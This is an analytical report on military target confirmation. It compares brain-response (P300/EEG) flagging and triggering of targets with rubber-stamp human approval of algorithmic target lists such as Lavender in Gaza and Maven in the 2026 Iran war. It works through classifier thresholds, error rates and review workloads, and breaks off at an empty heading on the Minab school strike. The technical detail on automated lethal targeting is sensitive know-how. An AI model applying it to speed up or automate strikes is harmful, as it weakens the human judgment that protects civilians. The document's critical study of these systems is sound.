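# Brain-response confirmation of targets compared with perfunctory human approval of algorithmic target lists

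## The human step between an algorithm's target and a strike

Target confirmation is the step in a military attack at which a person accepts or rejects each nomination, a possible target that software has proposed. Armed forces use such software to search satellite images, drone video and other sensor data because they collect far more than their analysts can look at.

The human step can take very different forms. An operator can click "accept" on one nomination after another, too quickly or with too little information to examine them. Or the operator can wear a cap of electrodes and watch a rapid series of images while a computer reads the brain's response to each one and treats a certain response as the sign of a target. Journalists have reported hurried approval in the wars in Gaza and Iran, though the armed forces concerned dispute those reports. Researchers have tested brain responses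 for sorting satellite images and warning soldiers of threats, but firing a weapon on a brain response is hypothetical.

### One nomination, from sensor to strike

The US military's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the pursuit of a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Pentagon has revised the manual since, most recently in April 2026, but the 2018 version is the latest public edition, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

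Suppose a drone films a missile launcher under some trees. In the find step, a computer-vision model picks out the shape in the video. On Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, the object then appears in a yellow box on a user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The first required human confirmation comes here, when an analyst checks whether the software has labelled the object correctly. Staff can pursue the object, keep watching it, hand it to slower planning, drop it, or add it to the no-strike list.

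In the fix step, operators point more sensors at the launcher to establish what it is and exactly where it is. This step produces a "positive identification", so it is a second point at which the target can be rejected. Operators then track the launcher to keep it in view.

Most of the legal work happens in the "target" step. Staff check the nominated target against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the force's own instructions on when it may fire) and the lists of restricted sites. They estimate the harm to whatever is nearby, match a weapon to the launcher and present an option to someone with the authority to approve it. Once it is approved, the order goes to a crew, who have a last chance to object because identification checks continue up to and during the attack. Damage assessment follows.

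There are therefore at least four kinds of confirmation, each answering a different question. A person can check whether a label is right by looking closely at a picture, but deciding whether the launcher may be destroyed at that place and time requires knowing who lives nearby and judging what its loss would be worth.

Software can bring these questions into one interface. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, one user selects a detected target, compares the available means of attack by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) draws on conversations with representatives of Palantir, the company that builds the platform. They described set-ups in which an operator approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon; in one example, a pilot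 needed only to release the missile. These are a vendor's examples of what the software permits, and they don't show how any army uses it in war. But the 2018 manual already allowed the final steps to go through with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process" where one aircraft can both find and attack a target.

The pace of decisions also matters. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, and army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including dismissals. If twenty people shared that load equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing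 and don't show how often reviewers catch a wrong nomination.

### Perfunctory approval

An approval is perfunctory if a person formally consents to a nominated target without an examination that could have changed the answer. An experienced gunner may need only two seconds to recognise a tank in the open, so a quick approval is not necessarily perfunctory. Taking longer does not help if the screen gives the person no basis for refusing.

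In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, describes what seems to be a case of perfunctory approval. An army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first came round to the system and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had picked those objects. The account is secondhand, concerns one man, and doesn't establish what other officers checked after him. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the same worry more generally, that approval could become "a mere formality".

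One reason people approve targets too readily is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. The Conversation, which takes the idea from a 2006 paper by the American researcher Mary Cummings, argues that an operator who is less likely to question the machine is a weaker check on its choice of targets. Relying on software that is usually right becomes a bias when the operator stops looking for the cases in which it is wrong.

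### Neural confirmation: the flag and the trigger

Neural confirmation means treating an operator's measured brain response to an image as the sign that the image shows a target. The response is usually the P300, a positive voltage change recorded from the scalp that starts roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare that they are looking for. It is evidence that something stood out as relevant to the task, but it does not show why. Researchers collect these responses quickly using rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), in which images appear one after another in the same place, several a second, while the viewer watches for targets.

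Neural confirmation has two designs, which differ in what the computer does with the brain response. In a neural flag, the response only sends the image to a person for conscious review. In a neural trigger, the response sets off an attack with no further human step.

In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts, in which three teams built prototypes that used brain signals to pick out images for a closer look (Seffers, *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence*). Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid image analysis using neural signals*, tested a design of this kind with seven military image analysts, who searched satellite images for surface-to-air missile sites. The researchers cut each image into small tiles and showed about ten a second, in bursts of about five seconds. A computer combined the brain recordings with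 the analysts' key presses and marked the likely sites on the full image, where an analyst could zoom in and confirm or reject them. The analysts searched almost six times as fast as they did with ordinary mapping software.

The sixfold gain appears to reflect only the speed of the display and to leave out the time needed to review the hotspots. Each tile covered 0.09 square kilometres. Six of the analysts saw each one for a tenth of a second, so they scanned 0.9 square kilometres a second, while the seventh needed a slower rate and scanned 0.6. The average is 0.86, which matches the scanning speed that Mathan and colleagues report. The researchers also scored the hotspots as hits and false positives, so the experiment tested the flagging and not the human confirmation that would follow.

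No software nominated targets in that experiment, and the analysts saw every tile. DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, launched in 2008, is closer to the case of interest. Software picked out possible threats from wide-angle video, and an operator wearing an electrode cap viewed about ten of the selected images a second. The system gave warnings and contained no weapon. In *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection*, DARPA (2012) reported 810 false alarms an hour from the camera and software alone, and five when an operator wearing the cap was added, with 91 percent of targets recognised. These are the agency's own figures, from a press release. They compare an operator wearing a cap with no operator at all, so they don't show how many of those false alarms an operator with an ordinary button would have removed.

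The neural trigger is hypothetical. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) describes one to test it against the law of war. A soldier with a brain implant watches a rapid series of images from the surroundings of an armed ground vehicle. When his brain responds to an image as a target, the computer orders the vehicle's machine gun to fire. This response, the P300, occurs some 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees the image and before he is aware of it. He can leave the system at any time, but he cannot stop a particular shot. Koecke contrasts this with an interface in which the soldier deliberately imagines pushing a button, which is a conscious order and much closer to pulling a trigger than to a P300 response.

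A false alarm leads to a second look if the brain response only flags an image for review, rather than to a burst of fire as it would if the response triggered the weapon. Flagging still has a weakness, because the reviewer must then click to approve the target. If the reviewer approves every flagged image without examining it, the approval is perfunctory despite the brain-response step.

### In, on and out of the loop

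Debates about such systems usually classify them by the human's role. In common usage, according to DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), a human "in the loop" is directly involved in a process, a human "on the loop" oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically, and a process with humans "off" or "out of" the loop has no human involvement. Koecke defines the categories more exactly for weapons, by whether the operator gives the command to attack, only supervises it, or need have no part in it. Governments have extended treaty talks through 2028 on out-of-the-loop weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once activated, according to the news outlet Anews.

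The targeter who clicks "accept" on every yellow box is in the loop, provided that no attack goes ahead without the click. On a literal reading, so is the soldier with the neural trigger, since the gun fires only when his brain supplies the signal. But Koecke concludes that this soldier cannot supervise his own subconscious, because the signal goes out before he knows of it. He would then fail even the weaker, on-the-loop standard of supervision.

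US officials still use the phrase. NDTV's report quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Both statements may well be true, but they would also be true if every reviewer approved everything, so they don't show what the human contributes. The human's position may also change, since the unpublished April 2026 doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, which would put the human on the loop rather than in it.

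A more useful distinction is between perfunctory and meaningful control. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), makes this distinction in explaining what "meaningful human control" should involve, which lawyers and governments dispute.

### What the law requires someone to judge

Three duties in the law of war apply to the decision before a strike. Koecke ties each to articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

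The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at lawful targets, which rules out civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Appearance does not settle whether someone is a lawful target, because an armed man in ordinary clothes may be a fighter or a farmer with a rifle.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker can expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage are different kinds of things, but the attacker has to weigh them, and a close-up of the target doesn't fully show either.

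Attackers must take precautions to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and keeping incidental harm as low as practicable. This duty requires constant care, so in Koecke's view, testing a weapon once before deployment cannot satisfy it.

A person who confirms a label does only part of what the principle of distinction requires. In the sequence set out in *JP 3-60*, the people who validate the target and approve the attack do much of the remaining work. A quick label check may therefore be harmless if someone later in the sequence makes a real decision, but it may do great damage if everyone later mistakes the check for that decision.

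### Four tests

Does a measured brain response put more human judgment into a strike than a hurried click? A P300 is evidence that a person saw the image and that something in it registered, whereas a click can come from someone who barely looked. But a person can think before clicking, while a P300 occurs before they have had time to deliberate. Four tests address separate parts of this question.

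1. Independence: could the person's answer have differed from the machine's? An operator who knows that the software has already picked an object may simply repeat its verdict. A brain response might escape that influence because it comes so early, or it might not, if expectation shapes what stands out.

2. Information added: how well does the answer separate correct nominations from wrong ones? The measures are the hit rate and the false-approval rate, the shares of correct and of wrong nominations that a check lets through. If the two rates are equal, a yes leaves the odds that the target is genuine exactly where they were.

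3. Content of the judgment: what is the person's answer about? "This looks like a launcher" is a smaller claim than "this attack is lawful", even when both take the form of one click or one voltage change.

4. Power to withhold: can the person refuse this particular strike, and does the refusal stop it? With a neural trigger there is no moment at which to refuse. With a click there is one, and whether it is worth anything depends on the operator's time and information, and on what happens to people who say no.

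## How a brain response is read as a target confirmation

An electrode cap records voltages on the operator's scalp. Three steps must come before a computer can treat those voltages as a sign that an image shows a target, and each affects what the confirmation means. Someone has to tell the operator what to look for, software has to learn how that operator's brain responds on finding it, and an engineer has to decide how strong a response counts as confirmation.

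### Instruction and calibration

The operator needs to know what counts as a target before the images start, because the brain response depends on the task as well as the picture. In *EEGFaceSem*, Ma, Davis and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 volunteers who watched computer-generated faces and looked for one feature at a time. A blond face was a target when they were looking for blond hair but not when they were looking for dark hair.

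The US Army Research Laboratory used a task closer to combat. In *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017) analysed recordings from 17 volunteers who watched scenes from a simulated desert town. The volunteers had to press a button whenever they saw a person carrying a weapon and keep a silent count. Before the experiment could begin, they had to report at least 75 percent of the armed people in a practice round.

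An operator who follows this instruction perfectly will still confirm a farmer with a rifle.

The computer then needs to be calibrated with example responses, preferably from the operator who will use it, because responses differ from person to person. The operator watches images that someone has already labelled correctly, and software works out how the responses to targets differ from the rest. Marathe and colleagues used 80 percent of each person's recording to train the software, 10 percent to check it and set the threshold, and the last 10 percent to test it. They repeated this ten times, using a different part of the recording as the test each time. All the parts came from the same kind of image, so the test doesn't show how well a calibration would work in a different town or in worse light.

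### From the image stream to a score

Marathe and colleagues showed two images a second with no gap between them. People often miss a target that appears shortly after another one, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. To avoid it, the researchers put at least two empty scenes after every scene with a person in it. They also placed all the figures near the centre of the image, and never in a window or behind a tree. Real enemies may appear in quick succession, away from the centre of the image or partly hidden.

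The computer logs when each image appears and cuts the recording into time windows, or epochs. In this experiment, each epoch covered the second after an image appeared, recorded at 64 electrodes. At two images a second, the next image appears halfway through the epoch. At DARPA's rate of ten a second, an epoch of this length would cover ten images, and part of what looks like a response to one image may be a response to its neighbours.

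The recording also picks up voltages from blinks and muscle movements. Marathe and colleagues removed some of these by hand, inspecting the recordings by eye and cutting out the bad stretches. They also excluded one of their original 18 volunteers, whose recording was too noisy. A system in military use would have to clean the signal automatically and in real time.

Averaged over many images, the difference between targets and other scenes is large. At an electrode towards the back of the head, armed people evoked 13.66 microvolts on average and empty scenes −0.44. But a single response is mixed with everything else that the brain is doing, so the computer has to combine evidence from many electrodes and many moments. Ries, Gibson and colleagues (2014), in *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems*, used a weighted sum for this:

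score = Σ w(t, n) × r(t, n)

Here r is the voltage at time t on electrode n, and w is the weight the software learned for that time and electrode during calibration. The sum runs over all times and electrodes. An image gets a high score if the response to it resembles this operator's earlier responses to targets.

A target can be present even when the score is low. Some of the targets Ries and colleagues used were small, distant or half hidden, and the ones that most participants failed to report also got the lowest scores. Responses to these targets were often late, and late responses are harder to detect in a fixed time window.

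### The threshold

The computer compares the score with a threshold to turn it into a yes or a no. Researchers usually describe a classifier's performance by its AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Marathe and colleagues reached an average AUC of more than 0.97 when the only choice was between armed people and empty scenes.

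Even with a classifier this good, missing fewer targets means wrongly confirming more non-targets. Suppose the scores of targets and non-targets form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.97. With the threshold halfway between the curves, the computer misses 9 percent of the targets and wrongly confirms 9 percent of the non-targets. Marathe and colleagues found similar rates, with both kinds of error below 10 percent.

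Suppose a commander wants to catch 95 percent of the targets. Lowering the threshold achieves this but raises wrong confirmations to about 16 percent. If he instead allows a wrong-confirmation rate of no more than 1 percent, the computer misses about 37 percent of the targets. Reducing both errors together requires a clearer signal or a better classifier.

Marathe and colleagues chose the threshold at which the hit rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by the widest margin. This is a reasonable default for a laboratory, but it treats a percentage point of missed targets and a percentage point of wrong confirmations as equally bad. Lowering the threshold makes sense for a neural flag, because the reviewer can throw out the extra images, but for a neural trigger it means shooting at more people who are not targets.

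Before the operator sees the first image, someone has to set a threshold for which scores count as consent. The scores come from the operator's brain responses, but two operators with identical responses could "confirm" different targets if their units use different thresholds.

A designer can also choose not to set a threshold. Ries and colleagues ranked the images by score and returned the top three to the operator. This method returns three images even when all the scores are weak, so it can only work as a neural flag, where a person may still reject all three.

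### What a high score is evidence of

Marathe and colleagues ran two versions of their experiment. In the easier one, every person in the images carried a weapon, and the stream included one image of a person for every 20 empty scenes. In the harder one, the stream included one image of an armed person and one of an unarmed person for every 14 empty scenes, and the volunteers had to respond only to the armed people.

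In the harder version, the classifier marked 38.84 percent (±8.71 points) of the unarmed people as targets and missed more of the armed people than in the easier version. Each block of images lasted two minutes and 14 seconds and would have contained about 17 unarmed people, so the computer would have "confirmed" six or seven of them as targets. *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* (2015) appears to be an earlier journal version of the same experiment, so the data are more than ten years old.

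Koecke cites this study for median error rates between 5 and 12 percent. That range is badly misleading if a reader takes it as the risk to unarmed people. Marathe and colleagues do not give it in the text of their results, and it is inconsistent with their figure for unarmed people. A median never lies more than one standard deviation from the mean, so if 8.71 is the standard deviation, the median error for unarmed people was above 30 percent. Koecke's range may describe the volunteers' button presses or the easier kinds of image. Her legal conclusion does not depend on the number, and the higher figure would strengthen it.

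The voltages suggest why the classifier failed. Unarmed people evoked a response of intermediate size, larger than that to an empty street and smaller than that to an armed person. Roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds after the image appeared, the responses to armed and unarmed people looked alike, and they separated only later. Marathe and colleagues think that the early part may reflect surprise at seeing something rare, and that the later part reflects the selection of a target. (Rarity matters in its own right, since the P300 is usually larger when targets are few.)

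A high score is therefore evidence that an image matched, at least roughly, what the operator was looking for. It doesn't identify the feature that produced the match, which could be a rifle or just a human shape in an empty street. It also doesn't record any judgment of what should be done about the person in the picture.

In *Towards Multiclass Brain-Computer Interface for Joint Human-Computer Image Analysis*, Lance, Ries and colleagues describe these techniques as limited to a choice between target and non-target. Some finer distinctions are possible. Using short video clips, Ries and colleagues distinguished the responses to moving people, people standing still and moving objects, with AUCs of 0.91, 0.91 and 0.86 when they compared each category with the rest. But someone has to define such categories in advance and train the software on each, so the output cannot convey an operator's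 observation that a child is standing next to the launcher.

Marathe and colleagues tested whether the computer's confidence was low enough for images of unarmed people that it could pass them to a person. They treated scores far from the threshold as confident. Confidence was lower on average for unarmed people, but even among the most confident classifications, their error rate stayed high, while the rate for armed people and empty scenes fell almost to zero.

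They then simulated a system in which a person labels the least certain images by hand. To reduce the error rate for unarmed people to 20 percent, the person would have to label about 30 percent of all images. At one second per image, this would add 60 percent to the total time. The simulation assumed that the person never makes a mistake, which is doubtful when human approval is perfunctory.

The volunteers also pressed a button during the same stream, which allows a rough comparison between the brain response and a deliberate answer. Including unarmed people made the button task harder too. The volunteers' response time to an armed person rose from 515 to 603 milliseconds, and they missed more than twice as many. Still, their median d′, a measure of how well someone separates targets from non-targets, was 3.49 in the harder version. If they missed targets and wrongly pressed for non-targets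 at the same rate, that rate would be about 4 percent.

The button looks far better than the classifier on these numbers, but the d′ score may pool unarmed people with the much more numerous empty scenes. If so, it is a poor measure of how often the volunteers pressed for an unarmed person. Marathe and colleagues also cite earlier work in which brain recordings sometimes indicated the correct answer when the person's button press was wrong. The brain response may therefore contain some information that the button press does not, but this experiment gives no reason to replace the button with it.

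### DARPA's threat-warning system

Researchers put together the stream of images in that experiment, whereas software does this from live video in DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. The system's tripod-mounted 120-megapixel camera has a 120-degree field of view, according to Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012). The computer keeps the images that evoke a P300 in the operator and filters out the rest.

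Besides people and vehicles, the software can pick out a bird flying by or a swaying branch, because these may be indirect signs of a threat, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *High Resolution, Human Cognition* (2012). An operator's response to a branch is a good reason to look there again, but it would not justify shooting.

DARPA tested the system in the desert at Yuma, Arizona, in tropical terrain in Hawaii and in open country at Camp Roberts, California. The tests produced 2,304 "target events" an hour, of which the system recognised 91 percent. The operator wearing the cap reduced false alarms from 810 an hour to five.

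The meaning of "target event" is unclear. If all 2,304 were real targets, the system missed about 207 of them an hour. If the number includes the 810 false alarms, there were 1,494 real targets and it missed about 134. In either case, missed targets far outnumbered false alarms, as a strict threshold would produce. The tests also presented an event every 1.6 seconds, whereas a sentry might watch for hours before anything happens. The figures don't show how the operator or the classifier would perform under those conditions.

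Military Embedded Systems compares the 91 percent with 53 percent for more traditional camera systems. This gap can't be attributed to the brain signal, because the new system also had a different camera and new software. The figures measure only whether the system detected targets. They don't include a separate error rate for people who look like targets but are not, which was the classifier's weak point in the army experiment.

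### A neural flag in a simulated vehicle

The US Army has also tried a neural flag for the commander of a ground vehicle, who normally searches the surroundings with a camera he steers himself. Touryan and colleagues described a simulator for this in a 2013 book chapter, *Integration of Automated Neural Processing into an Army-Relevant Multitasking Simulation Environment*. Koecke cites the chapter to show that people do well at RSVP when they only have to spot a combatant, not tell lawful from unlawful targets. The 2014 report by Ries and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the chapter, gives detailed results from what appears to be the same project.

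A computer drove the simulated vehicle through a city and stopped at each intersection, where participants had to find a person with a gun. At half of the intersections, they steered the camera. At the other half, they watched a rapid series of cropped images while the computer scored their brain responses, then looked at the three highest-scoring images to confirm the target. Between stops, participants watched for possible roadside bombs. They also had to answer radio messages.

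At five images a second, 14 participants took an average of about 14 seconds to find the target using the brain signal and 38 seconds using the camera. Accuracy was 85 percent with the brain signal and 80 percent with the camera, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five participants also tried two images a second, and Ries and colleagues found no significant difference in speed or accuracy at that rate.

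The neural flag more than halved the search time without a measurable loss of accuracy. But the comparison favoured it because the participants who watched the stream did not have to search the whole scene. The researchers had considered using an established algorithm to pick out eye-catching parts of the image, but it tended to pick parts without the target. Instead, they imitated a better filter by choosing the images by hand, with ten non-targets for each target. A real filter would sometimes leave out the target, and participants could not respond to a target they were never shown.

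In a preliminary test without brain recording, sixteen people searched the same kind of scene, either by steering the camera or by watching a short stream of hand-picked images. Their answers were right 85 percent of the time with the camera and 99 percent with the stream. This makes it even harder to tell what the brain signal contributed, because much of the benefit may come from showing people a few well-chosen images, which would also be possible with an ordinary button.

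In a separate session with 12 participants, those who pressed the key more accurately also tended to have brain responses that the classifier could read better, with a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that reading the brain response is least reliable for the least accurate operators, who most need help.

### Present accuracy

In a recent benchmark by Ma and colleagues, volunteers watched two faces a second and, without pressing a button, mentally noted whenever a face had the feature they were looking for. The best classifier, a small neural network, reached an average AUC of 0.74 when trained only on the volunteer being tested, 0.77 when trained only on other people, and 0.81 when trained on other people and then adjusted to the volunteer. A large model that other researchers had already trained on brain recordings did worse in all three cases.

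Under the same bell-curve assumption, a computer with an AUC of 0.81 misclassifies 27 percent of targets and 27 percent of non-targets when the threshold is halfway between the two averages. Limiting wrong confirmations to 5 percent of non-targets would mean missing about two-thirds of the targets.

This is well below the 0.97 that the army reached years earlier, but the task was harder. A face among similar faces is harder to spot than an armed man in an empty street. Targets were also less rare, at 20 of every 70 faces. Accuracy varied with the feature too, with an AUC of 0.86 for female faces but only 0.73 for old ones. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to how well the method detects subtle differences than to how well it detects tanks.

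Overlapping responses may also inflate such figures. Ma and colleagues checked this with a simpler classifier that had an AUC of 0.72 under normal conditions. They kept only the images whose neighbours were both non-targets, and ended each time window before the next face appeared. The AUC fell to 0.60. Part of the drop came from cutting off the end of the P300 rather than from removing the overlap. But at ten images a second, a window without overlap would last a tenth of a second and end before the P300 begins.

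Combining the responses of several viewers is much more accurate than relying on one. When Ma and colleagues pooled the predictions for all 30 volunteers, the AUC rose to 0.95. Ries and colleagues had five people view the same target from different angles, and the AUC rose from 0.89 for a single viewer to 0.99. Pooling cancels out errors that differ between viewers, but it would not remove a mistake they all share, such as responding to an unarmed man because he is the only person in the street. It also requires several people to attend to one image, even though armed forces adopt these systems because they have too few analysts.

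Almost all of these numbers come from tests in far easier conditions than combat. The volunteers in the face experiment sat in a quiet room with nothing else to do. The images in the vehicle simulator came from a video game. Tests with professionals have been small. Mathan and colleagues had seven military analysts, and the *NIA Phase I Report*, from the DARPA programme for intelligence analysts, describes a first experiment with three volunteer government analysts. These analysts were sorting images and were not under fire.

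Even modest distractions can make the brain reading less accurate. When Ries and colleagues asked people to watch two streams of images at once, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.69. An easy map task did not impair the brain reading, but the participants did worse on the map. A soldier in a moving vehicle would also face noise, fear and his own movements, so the laboratory figures are probably optimistic for a cap worn in battle.

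The neural trigger that Koecke imagines uses an implant, which picks up a much clearer signal than electrodes on the scalp. The clearer signal would not necessarily protect unarmed people, partly because the brain's early response to them resembles its response to someone with a gun.

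## How approval of machine-generated targets becomes a formality

Unlike a brain response, a click can be read without calibration or a threshold. Its value depends on how much the person examined before clicking, which depends largely on the organisation that set up the review.

### The approval step reported for Lavender

The most detailed account of perfunctory approval is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, published in April 2024. The Israeli army reportedly used a program called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had worked with AI-generated targets, according to the text reposted by Progressive Hub.

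According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave people a score from 1 to 100, with a high score indicating a likely militant. In the first weeks of the war, the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. Somebody has to decide how high a score puts a person on the list, much as someone has to set the threshold for a brain response.

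Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, according to the extract published by Longreads. It did not require them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone, or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that the human reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp". They would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. They knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases, and sometimes marked people with a loose connection to militant groups or none at all.

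Checking that a target is a man can catch only one kind of mistake. The reviewer would notice if the program had marked a woman, but a man who merely had a cousin in Hamas would pass the check as easily as a battalion commander. The reviewer could therefore refuse a nomination, but not for the most important reason, that the man was not a fighter.

If the 10 percent error rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because a person could be listed without being approved as a target or attacked.

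The officers also said that the army usually bombed the marked men at home, at night, with their families present. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the men so that the army could attack once they had gone home. A reviewer could not learn who else would be in the house from a 20-second check of a man's sex.

### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military rejected this account. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes the military as saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The military called some claims baseless and said others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law. It said its software includes information management tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence from various sources. According to the reply reported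 by The Conversation, its analysts must also examine targets independently.

The two accounts contradict each other on whether software picked out individuals as militants. Their conflict over the approval step may be smaller than it appears, because the military describes a rule that analysts must examine each target, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. An army can have such a rule and still let its officers treat the program's output "as if it were a human decision", a phrase from the investigation that iSideWith reproduces. Logs of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute.

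Without such logs, almost everything known about the approval step comes from anonymous sources. Fortune said it could not verify their accounts. Many later articles draw on the same six officers, so they add less support than their number suggests. Just Security, for example, uses Lavender to illustrate excessive trust in AI, but it cites the reporting rather than separate evidence of what the operators did. The Guardian also received the officers' accounts from Abraham's publications.

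Testimony from six people with first-hand experience is still good evidence of a general pattern, particularly when they describe conduct that reflects badly on themselves. It is weaker evidence for the exact numbers, since the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate and other officers may have taken longer.

The reports on Lavender changed the mind of at least one sceptical analyst, who wrote *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. The analyst had argued that an earlier Israeli system called Gospel played only a limited role in targeting, but concluded after the reports that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy.

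### Why reviewers stop examining targets

The obvious explanation is the number of names. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. The table shows how the total grows with longer reviews, and how many days 50 officers would need if each reviewed names for ten hours a day. The number of officers is assumed for illustration.

| Time per name | Total review time | Days for 50 officers |
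|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | less than half a day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 37 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 hours | 148 |

There were too many names for officers to spend two hours on each, but that doesn't explain why they spent only 20 seconds. Fifty officers spending five minutes on each name could have finished in less than a week. They had other duties, but an army at war could probably have found that much time if it had thought the review worthwhile.

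Before the war began, some in Israeli intelligence seem to have regarded human review as an obstacle that delayed targeting. *The Human–Machine Team*, a pseudonymous book, described a "human bottleneck" in finding new targets and in approving them. The Conversation reports that its author was later revealed to be the head of an important Israeli intelligence unit.

Pressure to produce targets makes this worse. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," an intelligence officer said in an account carried by Ynetnews. Even without a numerical quota, this pressure has a similar effect, because an officer who rejects a name has used time and has one fewer target to show for it.

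Reviewers also need evidence to examine. In the Lavender account, they weren't required to look at the raw intelligence, which is different from being unable to see it. The result may be much the same when time is short, since few people will open a file they don't have to. It is worse if reviewers can't access the evidence, because then even a conscientious person has only the machine's label to go on. Reviewers who see little besides a recommendation are also more prone to automation bias.

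Another cause is that approving a target carries little risk for the reviewer. Commanders are legally responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but a wrong approval is hard to discover because the dead man is still listed as a militant. A wrong rejection may come to light if the man later turns up in the fighting. An officer who cares about his career therefore has a reason to approve. This is the least well documented of the causes, and it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on testimony.

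The last cause, and probably the most important, is advance approval of a whole class of targets. According to the officers' account in Ynetnews, intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that the program was 90 percent accurate. The army then approved its extensive use. After that, an officer who asked whether a particular man was a fighter was questioning a decision his superiors had already made.

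A sample of this kind can show roughly how many names on a list are wrong, but not which ones. Finding the wrong names would have required a review of each one, which the army had told its officers they could skip. The important decision was to accept a 10 percent error rate, and the officers' later approvals only carried it out.

### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven Smart System throughout its targeting process. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association, it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it, including the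 direction and munitions.

In a video that Palantir posted that month, Stanley said that staff had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Maven now lets them plan a strike in one program and reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Some of the time saved was surely wasted on copying data between screens, but slow procedures also gave people more chances to notice a mistake. A faster process keeps those chances only if someone builds them in.

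Reports disagree about how much of the selection AI did. Lyngaas's sources said that tools such as Claude, Anthropic's language model, sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), however, Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for the military. Part of this disagreement may be about wording, since some people may say "point of interest" where others say "suggested target". The difference still matters, because a suggested target may need only a click to approve, while a point of interest needs further work before anyone can approve it.

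The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. That rate doesn't measure the time available for review, because officials had been developing possible Iranian targets for years. But reviewers were already under strain before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, says hundreds of new locations were reportedly added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. Each target came with a large amount of intelligence, some of it several years old.

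Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. No published evidence contradicts him. But Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for these decisions without explicitly limiting where the military may use AI in the steps that lead to them. A commander could make every final decision while depending on software for nearly everything he knows about the target.

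### The Minab school strike

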